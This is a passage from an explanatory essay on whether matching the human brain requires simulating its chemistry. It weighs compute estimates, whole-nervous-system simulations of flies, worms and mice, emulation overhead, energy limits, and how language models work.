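Neuropeptides matter, since they can change how whole circuits respond. But one review calls them "public announcements" from one population of neurons to another, and a program can represent such a signal once for all the neurons that receive it. Suppose, generously, that a program tracks 100 such substances around each of 10^11 neurons, updates each substance ten times a second and spends 100 FLOP on each update. That takes 10^16 FLOP/s, well within Carlsmith's range. The comparison by speed isn't conclusive, because many slow processes could add up. Marder also warns that neuroscientists separate fast and slow processes partly for convenience,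 although the two interact.

Glia are the brain's non-neuronal cells, which biologists long thought only supported neurons. But in zebrafish, astrocytes, a type of glial cell, accumulate evidence that the animal's actions are having no effect and then cause it to change its behaviour. If a glial cell took as much computation to model as a neuron, including all of them would roughly double the total. The actual increase may be smaller, because by one estimate a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron, and cells that did most of the brain's computing would be unlikely to use so little. However, astrocytes may have more connections than neurons, so counting cells could be misleading.

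The computation needed for learning is harder to estimate, because the molecular machinery at a synapse is intricate and neuroscientists don't agree on what rule it follows. The simplest candidates, Hebbian rules, strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity of the cells on either side, and take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the method engineers use to train artificial networks, roughly doubles the computation needed to run the network. In 2016, Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi proposed a more elaborate model of a synapse, with several internal variables that change at different speeds so that new memories don't quickly overwrite old ones. Carlsmith very tentatively estimates that it would multiply the computation by 2 to 30.

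All of these fit within his allowance of up to 100 FLOP per spike, but other assumptions lead to higher figures. Even if synapses seldom change strength, a program might have to update their internal chemistry continually. At 10 FLOP per synapse per millisecond, that would take 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP/s. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested that the brain may adjust individual ion channels as it learns, and these far outnumber synapses. Carlsmith regards learning as one of his largest uncertainties but doesn't take that as a reason to expect a high figure.

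### What neuroscientists still dispute

Neuroscientists have long disagreed about whether neurons communicate through the exact timing of their spikes or only through how many they send in a given period. Barn owls locate sounds using spikes timed to within a millisecond or less, so timing matters at least sometimes. But in one large simulation, adding or removing a single spike changed the whole network's pattern of firing within half a second. Noise in real brains constantly shifts spikes, so thinking can't generally depend on one exact pattern. Carlsmith guesses that average firing rates are enough in many cases but not all. If he is right, much of the precision that Beniaguev and colleagues required of their network was unnecessary.

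Neuroscientists also disagree about how much dendrites contribute in a living animal. Many of the striking results come from tissue in a dish, or need inputs to arrive in particular patterns. One team recorded from rats and found five to ten times as many spikes in the dendrites as in the cell bodies. Spikes use energy, so evolution would probably have eliminated these if they did nothing useful, but nobody has shown how much of this activity a model needs to include.

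Several experts Carlsmith consulted expected models simpler than Hodgkin-Huxley to be enough for task performance. Others were agnostic or leaned towards higher figures, among them Stephen Larson, who works on simulating a worm. Two people argued from evolution that neurons probably do something fairly simple, since human neurons don't look very different from those of much simpler animals. De Schutter disagreed, saying that evolution works by adding complexity and that many of the field's usual simplifications lack a solid scientific basis. Several experts admitted that opinions on the subject, sometimes including their own, are partly based on gut feeling or the tradition in which a scientist trained.

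Better measurements alone may not settle these disputes. As Marder told Carlsmith, researchers have to know what a circuit does before they can tell which of its details matter, and they don't know that for most of the brain.

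## How much detail have simulations of whole nervous systems needed?

Researchers can test more directly which details matter by leaving most of them out of a simulated nervous system and comparing the result with the animal. This works best for small animals, because the simulation needs a map of the neurons and synapses. Researchers have complete maps for the worm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly, but not for any mammal.

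### A fly brain with one adjustable number

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated the fruit fly's central brain with 127,400 simple integrate-and-fire neurons and about 50 million synapses. The more synapses one neuron makes onto another, the more each of its spikes changes the other's voltage. The only brain chemistry in the model is a prediction of which neurotransmitter each neuron releases, which determines whether it excites or inhibits the neurons it connects to.

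Nearly all the other numbers came from earlier experiments and models. The exception was the strength of a single synapse, which is the same throughout the model. According to Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, the team set it to match one known response. When sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, should reach about 80% of its maximum firing rate.

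To test the model, Shiu and colleagues simulated activating each of 106 types of cell in the brain's feeding region. They then used light to activate each type in real flies and watched whether the proboscis extended. The model predicted that 11 types would extend it, and 10 of them did. So did 4 of the 95 types the model had ruled out. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types. Answering "no" every time would have been right about 92, but it would have missed all 14 types that work, and the model found 10 of them. The wiring was essential to this. With the real connection strengths, sugar-sensing neurons always activated the motor neuron, but when the team shuffled the strengths at random, this happened in only one simulation out of 100.

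The model also identified a small circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae when their touch-sensitive neurons are active. Zanichelli and colleagues report that 91% of the model's 164 predictions about feeding and grooming were correct.

One of the model's failures involves chemistry. Usnea cells are important for feeding in real flies but not in the model. Shiu and colleagues suspected that these cells signal with neuropeptides, which the model omits. When they suppressed a neuropeptide-processing gene in only those cells, the flies behaved as if the cells had been silenced. Another failure probably has a simpler cause. Every neuron in the model is silent until stimulated, so activating an inhibitory cell by itself has no effect. In a real fly, the same cell may work by quieting a second inhibitory cell that is already active.

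### Giving the fly a body

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu now works, released a video of a simulated fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats. The company claims to have connected a complete brain emulation to a virtual body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*.

Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. The brain is essentially Shiu's model with a published model of the visual system attached. Other researchers had also built the body, which has 87 joints and moves in a physics simulator. Brain and body exchange information every 15 milliseconds. The brain sends only a few signals, such as when to turn and how fast to walk, and separate controllers trained to imitate real flies move the legs. The engineers chose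 by hand how strongly each brain signal affects the body. Vision has so far had little influence on the fly's behavior, and hunger, hormones and learning are mostly missing.

Lifelike movement is therefore poor evidence that the simulated brain is accurate. About two weeks after Eon's announcement, another team posted a paper in which a network based on a worm's wiring map controlled a virtual fly's body. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* presents this as a warning about using deep learning to model biology. A trained controller can make the body move convincingly with almost any simulated brain. Shiu's tests of individual cell types are better evidence, because their predictions depended on the fly's own wiring.

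### Why there is still no complete worm

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers published a map of their wiring in 1986. People who doubt that brains can be simulated often point out how little progress has followed. When Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had simulated a worm that behaved like the real animal across a range of situations. That was still true when Zanichelli and colleagues finished their review in September 2025, although simulated worms had improved.

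OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, simulates the worm from its ion channels up to its muscles. Its worm can crawl, but what happens to the body doesn't affect the nervous system. BAAIWorm, from 2024, adds this feedback from the body. It models 136 neurons, each divided into compartments less than two micrometres long, and 14 types of ion channel. Its worm senses a chemical in its surroundings and zigzags towards it.

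BAAIWorm's neurons are far more detailed than those in Shiu's fly, yet it reproduces only one kind of behaviour. This is at least partly because measurements are lacking. Its builders checked only five of the simulated neurons against electrical recordings. They estimated the rest by grouping cells with similar functions, and adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms. The wiring map doesn't include the strength of each synapse, and no experiment has recorded 90% of a worm's neurons at once. Brain emulation is also a small field, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it.

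The worm is also an awkward test of spike counting, since most of its neurons are thought to signal with smoothly varying voltages instead of spikes. Its wiring varies between individuals, as it does in people, and as many as 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

### Signals that bypass the synapses

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how well the wiring map predicts how signals travel through a living worm. They used a laser to activate one neuron at a time, for up to half a second, and recorded calcium levels in the other neurons as a sign of activity. In 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. Only 1,310, or 6%, passed their strict test for a reliable response.

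They then built a model from the wiring map and simulated the same experiment. Pairs for which the model predicted a large response tended to have larger measured responses, but overall the model did worse than guessing the average response for every pair, scoring below zero on a scale where 1 is perfect. Some neurons responded strongly to cells that had almost no wired route to them, and many pairs joined by a synapse showed no response.

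Part of the problem was that the map doesn't show how strong a connection is, and doesn't always show whether it excites or inhibits. When Randi and colleagues fitted the strengths and signs to their data, the model's agreement with the data improved but was still poor.

Another part was signalling by neuropeptides and some other chemicals that drift between cells outside the synapses. The team repeated the experiment in mutant worms that have trouble releasing these chemicals. The wiring map predicted signals somewhat better in the mutants than in normal worms, as one would expect if the missing signals had been interfering with the predictions. In 53 pairs, the mutants lacked a response that was reliable in normal worms. Some of these signals arrived in less than a second, so they can act much like ordinary neurotransmitters.

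This is the clearest case of a wiring-based simulation leaving out a chemical process it needs, but it gives Humbali little support. Randi and colleagues also used their measurements to predict how neurons fluctuate together in an undisturbed worm, and their predictions were better than those of any model based on wiring. They described each pair of neurons only by how activity in one changes activity in the other over time. This included the effects of neuropeptides without representing any molecules.

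Nobody had added neuropeptides to a worm simulation by September 2025, for lack of data rather than computing power. The worm has about 300 neuropeptides and about 300 neurons, so tracking the level of each peptide around each neuron would take about 90,000 numbers, which an ordinary laptop could update easily. But modellers lacked data on which cells release which peptides, how far the peptides spread and what they do on arrival. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* supplies some of this data in a draft map that combines gene activity with tests of which peptides bind to which receptors. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, from December 2025, starts smaller, with only a core group of neurons involved in moving forwards and backwards. It compares the simulated effect of stimulating each neuron with Randi's measurements.

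The worm may also rely on these signals more than larger animals do. Chemicals drift across its millimetre-long body quickly, but Randi and colleagues note that a mammal's larger brain might limit their speed, strength or reach. Their worms were immobilised, and the genetic changes that made the experiment possible had left them less active than normal.

### Mouse and human brains on supercomputers

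The most detailed recent simulation of a mammalian cortex ran on the Fugaku supercomputer. The University of Electro-Communications (2025) in Tokyo, which carried it out with the Allen Institute in Seattle, reports that it included almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 connected regions of the mouse cortex. The program represents each neuron as a branching tree of compartments and tracks the flow of ions and the voltage in each compartment. Liarokapis (2025) reports in *Simulation of How Brain Works* that simulating one second of activity took about 32 seconds.

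Researchers have run larger simulations with simpler neurons:

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Time per simulated second | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku (2025) | Almost 10 million | 26 billion | Many compartments | About 32 seconds | Activity at rest |
| Human-scale cerebellum (2021) | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | Single point | 578 seconds | A reflex eye movement |
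| Whole human brain (2024) | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Single point | 65 to 119 seconds | Match with brain scans |
| Human cortex scale on JUPITER | 20 billion | 100 trillion | Simple spiking | Full run still to come | Whether the network fits |

Only the cerebellum simulation did anything resembling a task. It reproduced the reflex that makes the eyes follow a moving scene, and its cells fired at rates within the range found in animals. A team tuned the whole-brain model to scans of people rating images. The model's output then correlated with the volunteers' ratings at about 0.66, where 1 would be a perfect match, but that is weak evidence that the simulated brain could judge an image on its own. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes the mouse cortex as being "in resting state". Futurism reports only a demonstration that a network of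 this size could be scaled up to run on JUPITER, one of the world's fastest supercomputers.

None of these simulations had a synapse-by-synapse wiring map, so their builders filled in the connections from statistics, brain scans or the typical shapes of cells. Anton Arkhipov, who co-led the mouse project, told GeekWire that it showed such a simulation was technically feasible, but that a realistic model would need much more experimental data. If these simulated brains can't think, their lack of neurotransmitter molecules is only one of many possible reasons. Others are that most of their connections are guesses and that hardly anyone has given them a body or a task.

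Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Arkhipov and Shiu, say that memory and the speed of moving data now limit mammalian simulations more than processing power does. They estimate that simple neuron models need 0.3 million to 4 million FLOP/s per mouse neuron. At that rate, 86 billion human neurons would need between 3 × 10^16 and 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, around the top of Carlsmith's range.

Other researchers model the activity of neurons without simulating the biology that produces it. One team recorded 67,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice watching films, and trained an artificial network to predict each neuron's activity. The network could also predict responses to films not used in training. The team built it without simulating ion channels or copying the mouse's wiring.

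### Missing measurements or missing molecules?

A simulation with the right level of detail will still fail if its numbers are wrong. Finding out whether the detail or the numbers caused a failure requires changing the amount of data or the amount of detail while keeping the other roughly constant. Nobody has done this systematically, but the history of fly models comes close.

Before the full wiring map was available, two teams simulated the fly's brain using only about 15% of its neurons and guessed at the connections, for example from which cells lay close together. One team used simple integrate-and-fire neurons, and the other used the much more detailed Hodgkin-Huxley equations. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, both simulations had limited ability to predict what particular cells would do. Shiu's team then used simple neurons with the real wiring and did far better. In this case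 the improvement came from the wiring, and extra detail inside each cell had not made up for the lack of it.

A 2024 model of the fly's visual system also suggests that a simulation can leave out much of the brain's chemistry. The researchers knew which neurons were connected but not how strongly, so they fixed the wiring and set the strengths by training the model to detect movement in film clips, without any additional chemistry. The model's neurons don't spike, but they developed the same preferences for direction as the corresponding cells in real flies.

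However, the tests that coarse models have passed mostly involve reflexes that last a few seconds. Learning, hunger, sleep and mood depend more on slow chemical signals, which most of these models leave out. General intelligence requires learning, so a simulated fly extending its proboscis at the right moment is only indirect evidence about general intelligence. The tests show at most that nervous systems can turn sensation into useful action in ways that don't depend on the positions of individual molecules.

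Failures are even harder to interpret, because copying an animal is more demanding than matching its abilities. A simulated worm has to turn when a real worm would, and for the same internal reasons, while a program that only has to find food can compare the concentration of a chemical in two places and move towards the higher one. Different settings of the Blue Brain Project's rat-cortex simulations could produce the same activity, as in the models of the crab's stomach circuit, so critics object that a good match doesn't show the mechanism is right. This is a serious problem for understanding rats, but not for matching their performance.

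Zanichelli and colleagues call the question of which biological details a faithful emulation needs "central" and "unresolved". They recommend measuring small animals as completely as possible, including the molecules at their synapses, and then finding out which details a simulation can leave out. Humbali would have a much stronger case if a simulation of a thoroughly measured worm reproduced the worm's behavior only when it tracked individual neurotransmitter molecules. Nobody has measured a worm thoroughly enough to run that test.

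## Is the brain close to the cheapest way of being intelligent?

A program that only had to match a worm's abilities might not need to simulate individual neurotransmitter molecules, even if a faithful copy of the worm did. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Eliezer replies that Humbali's claim could be literally true only if nearly every molecular movement at the brain's synapses did useful work and no program could do the same work more simply. He says Humbali is in effect supposing that the brain already uses computation about as efficiently as anything could.

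Humbali's conclusion about how much computation is needed could hold even if the simulation were somewhat simplified. Following every released neurotransmitter molecule would take roughly 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP/s, while Carlsmith's range based on counting spikes ends at 10^17. A program that left out nine-tenths of the molecular work would still need at least a thousand times more computation than the top of Carlsmith's range. Getting down to 10^17 would require reducing the computation by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. Reductions of this size are common when programs imitate computers.

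### What it costs to imitate a machine

A laptop can multiply two numbers with its own processor, or it can simulate a pocket calculator's chip, transistor by transistor, and have the simulated chip multiply them. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives this example in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. Both methods give the same answer, but the simulation takes vastly more computation. Emulation overhead is the extra computation spent on imitating a machine's parts instead of doing its job directly.

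Programmers have measured this overhead. The 6502, a simple processor from the 1970s, ran at about a million clock cycles per second. In his report for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith describes a transistor-level simulation of it that managed about a thousand cycles per second on a computer running at a billion cycles per second. Each simulated cycle therefore took about a million of the computer's own cycles.

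Carlsmith calculates a similar gap for the V100 chip, which has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a billion clock ticks per second. Counting one operation per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10^19 operations per second, 200,000 times what the chip delivers.

The overhead shrinks when the imitation can be less exact. The Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, ran at about 3 million cycles per second. According to an article that Byrnes cites, a programmer who wanted to imitate it perfectly struggled to make his emulator keep up on a PC running at 3 billion. In the 1990s, rougher emulators had worked well on PCs running at 25 million, though they needed special fixes for some games and didn't reproduce every pixel.

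| Machine imitated | How closely | Cost of one original cycle or operation |
|---|---|---|
| 6502 processor | Every transistor | About 1,000,000 cycles |
| V100 chip | Every transistor (calculated, not run) | About 200,000 operations |
| Super Nintendo | Almost perfectly | About 1,000 cycles |
| Super Nintendo | Well enough to play | About 8 cycles |

Clock speeds are only a rough measure of computation, since a modern PC does more in each cycle than an old one. Even so, imitating every transistor clearly takes far more computation than running the same game.

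Brains might not allow such large savings. Carlsmith warns that there is no easy way to match computer parts with brain parts. Evolution also had no reason to separate the brain's levels of detail as cleanly as engineers separate a computer's. Removing the overhead also requires knowing what the machine is doing. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502 chip, in which they could observe and alter anything. They found interesting patterns but no meaningful description of how the chip processes information.

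Engineers who understood brains that poorly might at first write a program full of useless detail. But Byrnes expects that within about three years of such a program becoming widely known, somebody would work out which part was necessary and write a leaner version.

### Fast steps and exact parts

Eliezer claims that a computer could match a person with fewer operations than the brain uses. He doesn't need a claim this strong to refute Humbali, because a program could be much less efficient than the brain and still need far less computation than a chemical simulation. But his reasons help show where savings might come from.

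One reason is that neurons are slow. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, though a few rare types, such as those bats use for echolocation, reach 1,000. Neuroscientists have a rule of thumb, the 100-step rule, that anything the brain does in the time it takes to perceive something can involve no more than about 100 steps in sequence. The brain makes up for this by doing very many things at once. A fast processor can imitate many slow parts by working through them in turn, but the reverse doesn't always work, because each step of a calculation may depend on the result of the one before.

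A computer may have to do far more work to finish a task in fewer steps. Suppose it has to find a name in an alphabetical list of a million. If it has time for 20 steps, it can check the middle of the list, discard the half that can't contain the name, and repeat, which takes about 20 comparisons. If it has time for only one step, it must compare the name with all million entries at once, which is 50,000 times as many comparisons. A reader's comment on Jacob Cannell's essay *Brain Efficiency* makes the same point about the sine function. A program that had to calculate a sine in two clock cycles would need a giant table of stored answers, but with 200 cycles it could do without one.

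Byrnes thinks the whole cerebellum may be a workaround for slow signals. It contains about 69 billion neurons, roughly 80% of the brain's total, but makes up only about 10% of its mass. A very small number of people have no cerebellum, and a few of them reportedly have little or no loss of intelligence. Carlsmith doubts this means a computer could do without 80% of the brain's computation. Other people without a cerebellum have severe impairments, and he expects that some tasks, perhaps surgery or calligraphy, depend on it heavily.

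Computers can't always exploit their speed either. Cannell points out that a processor that works one step at a time often has to wait for data from memory. AI chips get most of their computing power from doing many operations at once, as brains do. How much a general intelligence could save by doing more steps in sequence is therefore unclear and would depend on the task.

Eliezer's next reason is that neurons are noisy, while transistors are exact. A program can imitate noise with little computation by adding a random number, but noisy parts can do an exact calculation only if there are many of them. If n neurons carry the same value with independent errors, the error of their average is proportional to 1/√n. Ten times the precision therefore takes a hundred times as many neurons. A digital computer gets the same improvement by adding about four bits to one number.

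Recordings suggest that the brain has a lot of redundancy. Carlsmith cites work from 2017 suggesting that about ten variables can describe most of the activity in a local network of thousands of neurons. If a program could track those variables and ignore the individual cells, even the estimates based on spikes would be much too high. Carlsmith didn't have time to pursue this. A summary that captures most of a network's activity might also miss something important.

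Eliezer also argues that evolution has had less time to refine the brain than older biological machinery. ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the cell's main fuel, wastes almost no energy, but it is more than 1.5 billion years old and nearly all of life's chemistry depends on it. Neurons are younger, and to be ready to fire again they have to pump thousands of ions back across each stretch of membrane. He estimates that the brain uses about half a million times the physical minimum energy for its computation. The brain's methods for general intelligence are much more recent than neurons, so he expects evolution to have refined them even less.

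This is only an analogy, because wasting energy is different from wasting computational steps. A brain could in principle run the best possible algorithm on cells that waste a lot of energy. Carlsmith gives more direct reasons to expect the brain to use more steps than it needs. It had to evolve within a small volume, on little energy, from a limited genome and with slow, unreliable parts, and evolution couldn't start over with a new design. Evolution also tends to produce good designs rather than the best possible ones. But we can't tell from these reasons how much computation the brain wastes.

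### What 20 watts can pay for

The brain's energy supply also limits how much ordinary computation it can perform. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020) explains the relevant law of physics, Landauer's principle. Erasing a bit means putting it into a known state, say 0, whether it was 0 or 1 before. Two possibilities become one, and since total disorder can't decrease, the surroundings have to absorb some heat. The minimum energy is

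E = k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, T is the absolute temperature, and ln 2 is about 0.693. The brain's temperature is about 310 kelvin and it uses up to 20 watts, or 20 joules per second. So:

1.38 × 10^−23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^−21 joules per bit

20 joules per second ÷ 3 × 10^−21 joules per bit ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second

This limit is generous because it assumes that the brain spends all its energy on erasing bits and that each erasure uses only the theoretical minimum. By one rough estimate, about 40% of the brain's energy goes to work other than signalling.

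Converting bits erased into FLOP requires an assumption about how many bits each FLOP erases. An ordinary computer that adds two 8-bit numbers and keeps only the result erases at least 8 bits, and circuits that multiply numbers erase many more. Carlsmith also considers the brain's supply of ATP, the molecule that fuels cells. The brain uses at most about 2 × 10^20 ATP molecules per second, and Christiano was very confident that it would need at least ten of them to do anything as useful as a FLOP.

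| Assumption | Most FLOP/s on the brain's energy |
|---|---|
| Each FLOP erases one bit | 7 × 10^21 |
| Each FLOP combines two 8-bit numbers and erases 8 bits | 9 × 10^20 |
| Each FLOP uses one ATP molecule | 2 × 10^20 |
| Each FLOP uses ten ATP molecules | 2 × 10^19 |
| Each FLOP is an 8-bit multiplication in present-day circuits | About 10^19 |

Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of 10^43 FLOP/s for tracking every molecule is about 10^21 times the highest of these limits, so the brain can't be doing that much ordinary computation. The estimate measures how much arithmetic a computer needs to predict movements that real molecules make without any arithmetic. Simulating a large mug of water in the same way would also take about 10^43 FLOP/s.

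The estimate for released neurotransmitter alone, 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP/s, is much closer to the limit. If the program uses 32-bit numbers and each operation erases at least 32 bits, it would erase 3 × 10^22 to 3 × 10^23 bits per second, about 4 to 40 times as many as the brain has the energy to erase. So unless the brain computes without erasing many bits, at least part of this simulation must be overhead too.

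The exception is important because Landauer's principle limits erasure, and computation doesn't always require erasure. If a computer multiplies two numbers and keeps the product and one of the numbers, no information is lost, because it can recover the other number by division as long as the one it kept isn't zero. In theory, a computer can do any calculation in reversible steps like this, with only moderate extra time and memory. Michael Frank works on computers of this kind (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank, January 22, 2020*, 2020). If the brain were a reversible computer, it could do more than 7 × 10^21 operations per second on 20 watts.

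The brain probably doesn't use reversible computing, which saves energy only if the hardware wastes almost none. A single spike in the cortex releases more than ten billion times the minimum energy for erasing a bit. The brain is also warm and noisy, its parts are large, and many of its signals depend on drifting chemicals. Frank expects that practical reversible hardware would make today's best devices look crude. Riedel adds that the brain has to discard a lot of information to be useful. To decide which way to dodge a flying rock, it reduces the light from trillions of photons to "left" or "right". Christiano is more cautious about ruling out reversible computing, because brains might have relied on it from the start if evolution had found useful reversible mechanisms.

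Carlsmith finds the evidence about wasted energy more convincing than the argument from Landauer's principle alone. Both arguments also assume that one FLOP is enough to replace the brain's smallest useful operation. He and several of the experts he consulted found this plausible, but it doesn't follow from physics.

According to Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Achieves 79% Energy Efficiency*, a recent theoretical paper by two researchers in Nanjing proposes that the brain's electrical activity lets it process information much closer to the Landauer limit, at 79% efficiency. This is hard to reconcile with the energy released by each spike. Even if the proposal were right, it wouldn't help Humbali, because a brain erasing bits at 79% of the maximum rate would still be below the maximum.

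### The case for an efficient brain

Cannell rejects Eliezer's figure of half a million. In *Brain Efficiency*, he argues that the brain is probably within a factor of about ten of the physical limits on energy efficiency for a computer of its size. He says that a bit holding only the Landauer minimum of energy would flip at random too often to be useful. He allows up to one electronvolt for a reliable bit, about 50 times the minimum.

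Cannell also treats a synapse as a device that multiplies using continuous quantities instead of digits. Its signal is made up of separate particles, and random variation in their number makes it less precise. With N particles the relative error is about 1/√N, so distinguishing 256 levels, the equivalent of 8 bits, takes about 256², or 65,536, particles. He rounds this up to about 100,000 and notes that it matches estimates of how many ions enter a cell when a synapse is active. Sending signals along the brain's wiring uses about as much energy as the synapses do.

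The brain's slowness may be efficient in the same sense. Cannell calculates that a brain running a thousand times faster would give off about 10 kilowatts of heat, and one running a million times faster about 10 megawatts, which would make its surface hotter than the sun's. He argues that a slow machine with a huge memory can do more on a fixed supply of energy than a fast one with a small memory.

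*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes Cannell's physics. A reliable bit must hold more energy than the minimum, but a well-designed device could recover most of that energy when erasing the bit. A digital 8-bit multiplication could in principle use less than 0.32 electronvolts, whereas Cannell's method implies about 6,000. Physics also sets no minimum energy for moving information. For example, a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

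Cannell replied that he meant conventional computers, the kind engineers know how to build, and agreed that he should say so more consistently. So the two sides disagree less than they seemed to, since the brain could be close to the best that conventional technology allows and still be far from the limits set by physics.

Humbali's claim, however, is about the efficiency of the brain's algorithms, which depends on how many operations they need to complete a task. Energy efficiency measures how many operations a machine gets from each joule, and hardware efficiency also depends on how fast, small and reliable the machine's parts are. Humbali needs the brain's algorithms to be close to the best possible and to include the movements of the brain's molecules.

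*Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* (Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues, 2026) points out that brains learn and adapt over a lifetime using orders of magnitude less energy than modern AI systems. If the brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts, it performs about 150 times as many operations per joule as a 300-watt V100 GPU. But even if brain cells use very little energy per operation, the algorithm they run could use more operations than intelligence requires.

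Cannell says little about algorithms. He leaves out the efficiency of the methods people learn, and he accepts there is a strong case that brains are inefficient at recent tasks such as multiplying large numbers. For older tasks he relies mainly on vision. People can recognise what they see in 0.1 to 1 second, which leaves time for only a dozen to a hundred steps, and he concludes that the brain uses close to the fewest steps possible. This limit is almost the same as Eliezer's 100-step rule, and a small number of steps doesn't show that the total work is small. In the name-search example, the method with the fewest steps needed by far the most comparisons.

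Even if Cannell is right, his view doesn't support Humbali. He thinks a single graphics chip from 2021 could do enough arithmetic to run a network the size of a brain at the brain's slow pace, although the chip's memory would be a thousand times too small. In the comments on *Brain Efficiency*, he adds that closely emulating a brain could take arbitrarily more computation than the brain performs. If the brain is close to the best possible design, a computer may need about as many operations as the brain uses, which on Cannell's figures is roughly the number that spike-based estimates give.

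### How much could a better design save?

Christiano suggests that the brain comes within an order of magnitude or two of the best possible method at some demanding task. If so, and if the brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s, a machine that matched people at everything would need at least 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s. That would rule out enormous savings over the brain, but it is still at least a million times less than the chemical simulation would need.

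Christiano also thinks the brain is very inefficient at some other tasks. In a 2018 interview that Byrnes quotes, he said playing chess much better than a person takes a brain far smaller than an insect's. He found it quite conceivable that a mind only as smart as a crow, but designed for science and engineering, would be much better at both than people are. The brain could be efficient at vision and still inefficient at chess, because evolution had far longer to improve its vision.

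Yudkowsky thinks far less computing power would be enough. In a discussion quoted in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he says that a superintelligence could probably run a mind as capable and as fast as a person's on a 286, a 1982 computer chip. He also wouldn't be surprised if people eventually managed it on a home computer from 1995. Byrnes knows of no written justification for either claim and reports a good objection to the first. A system that sees in real time has to do at least a few operations on every pixel of every frame, and that alone would be too much for a 286. The chip can also use only 16 megabytes of memory, which Byrnes suspects is too little to hold what a person knows.

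Byrnes takes a position between people who expect AI to become far more efficient than the brain and people who expect it to remain far less efficient for a long time. The first group argues that evolution hardly selected for skills such as programming. He is unconvinced, because when people propose a better way to organise intelligence, he usually finds that the brain already works that way or does something better. The second group argues that evolution filled the brain with finely tuned machinery, but he thinks a small team of programmers could reproduce that tuning by trial and error. He guesses that leaving out abilities a machine doesn't need, such as smell, would roughly double its efficiency.

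He is less certain about the difference between neurons and silicon, because an algorithm that runs well on one may run badly on the other. He expects this to favour computers, but it could favour the brain. Carlsmith points out that cells may get some useful computation, with almost no extra resources, from continuous quantities or complicated chemical reactions that would take a lot of arithmetic to reproduce.

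This worry is more plausible than Humbali's because it doesn't require every molecule to matter. It would be justified if intelligence depended on even one process that a computer couldn't replace without a lot of compute. The NMDA receptor seemed a good candidate until researchers found a way to model its effects with much less compute.

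## What do AI systems that do not copy the brain show?

If general intelligence depended on a chemical process that no simpler calculation could replace, AI systems built without that process should fail at tasks that require it. Engineers have built many such systems, and the most capable are large language models, programs that learn from text and produce more of it. Their designers borrowed a little from neuroscience but did not try to reproduce what happens at a synapse.

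### How a language model computes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers. It then passes these lists through dozens of layers. Each layer first updates every token's list with information from earlier tokens, a step called attention. In "the cup fell off the table and it broke", for example, the list for "it" can take in information from "cup". The layer then puts each list through a network of simple units. A unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ computes

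output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

The w's are parameters, and f is a simple fixed function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

The parameters begin as random numbers. During training, the model predicts the next token in an enormous amount of text, and after each batch a computer adjusts every parameter slightly to make the right token more probable. Companies then add reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for results such as a correct answer or a working program. The finished model can write out its reasoning before it answers. It becomes an agent when software lets it search the web or run programs and continue from the results.

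A language model's units descend from early mathematical models of the neuron, and its parameters do roughly what synaptic weights do. This is the closest it comes to having neurotransmitters. The program multiplies two numbers where a synapse would release thousands of molecules. It has no vesicles, receptors, drifting chemicals or spikes. Unlike synapses, which keep changing, its parameters normally stay fixed while people use it.

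### Results in mathematics and physics

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that is closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The developers of Lean and its mathematical library declared their "full confidence" in the proof the next day, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). Dozens of people reproduced the check, and programs written by separate teams accepted the proof, according to 刘's *黎曼猜想证明获认证* (2026), an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai.

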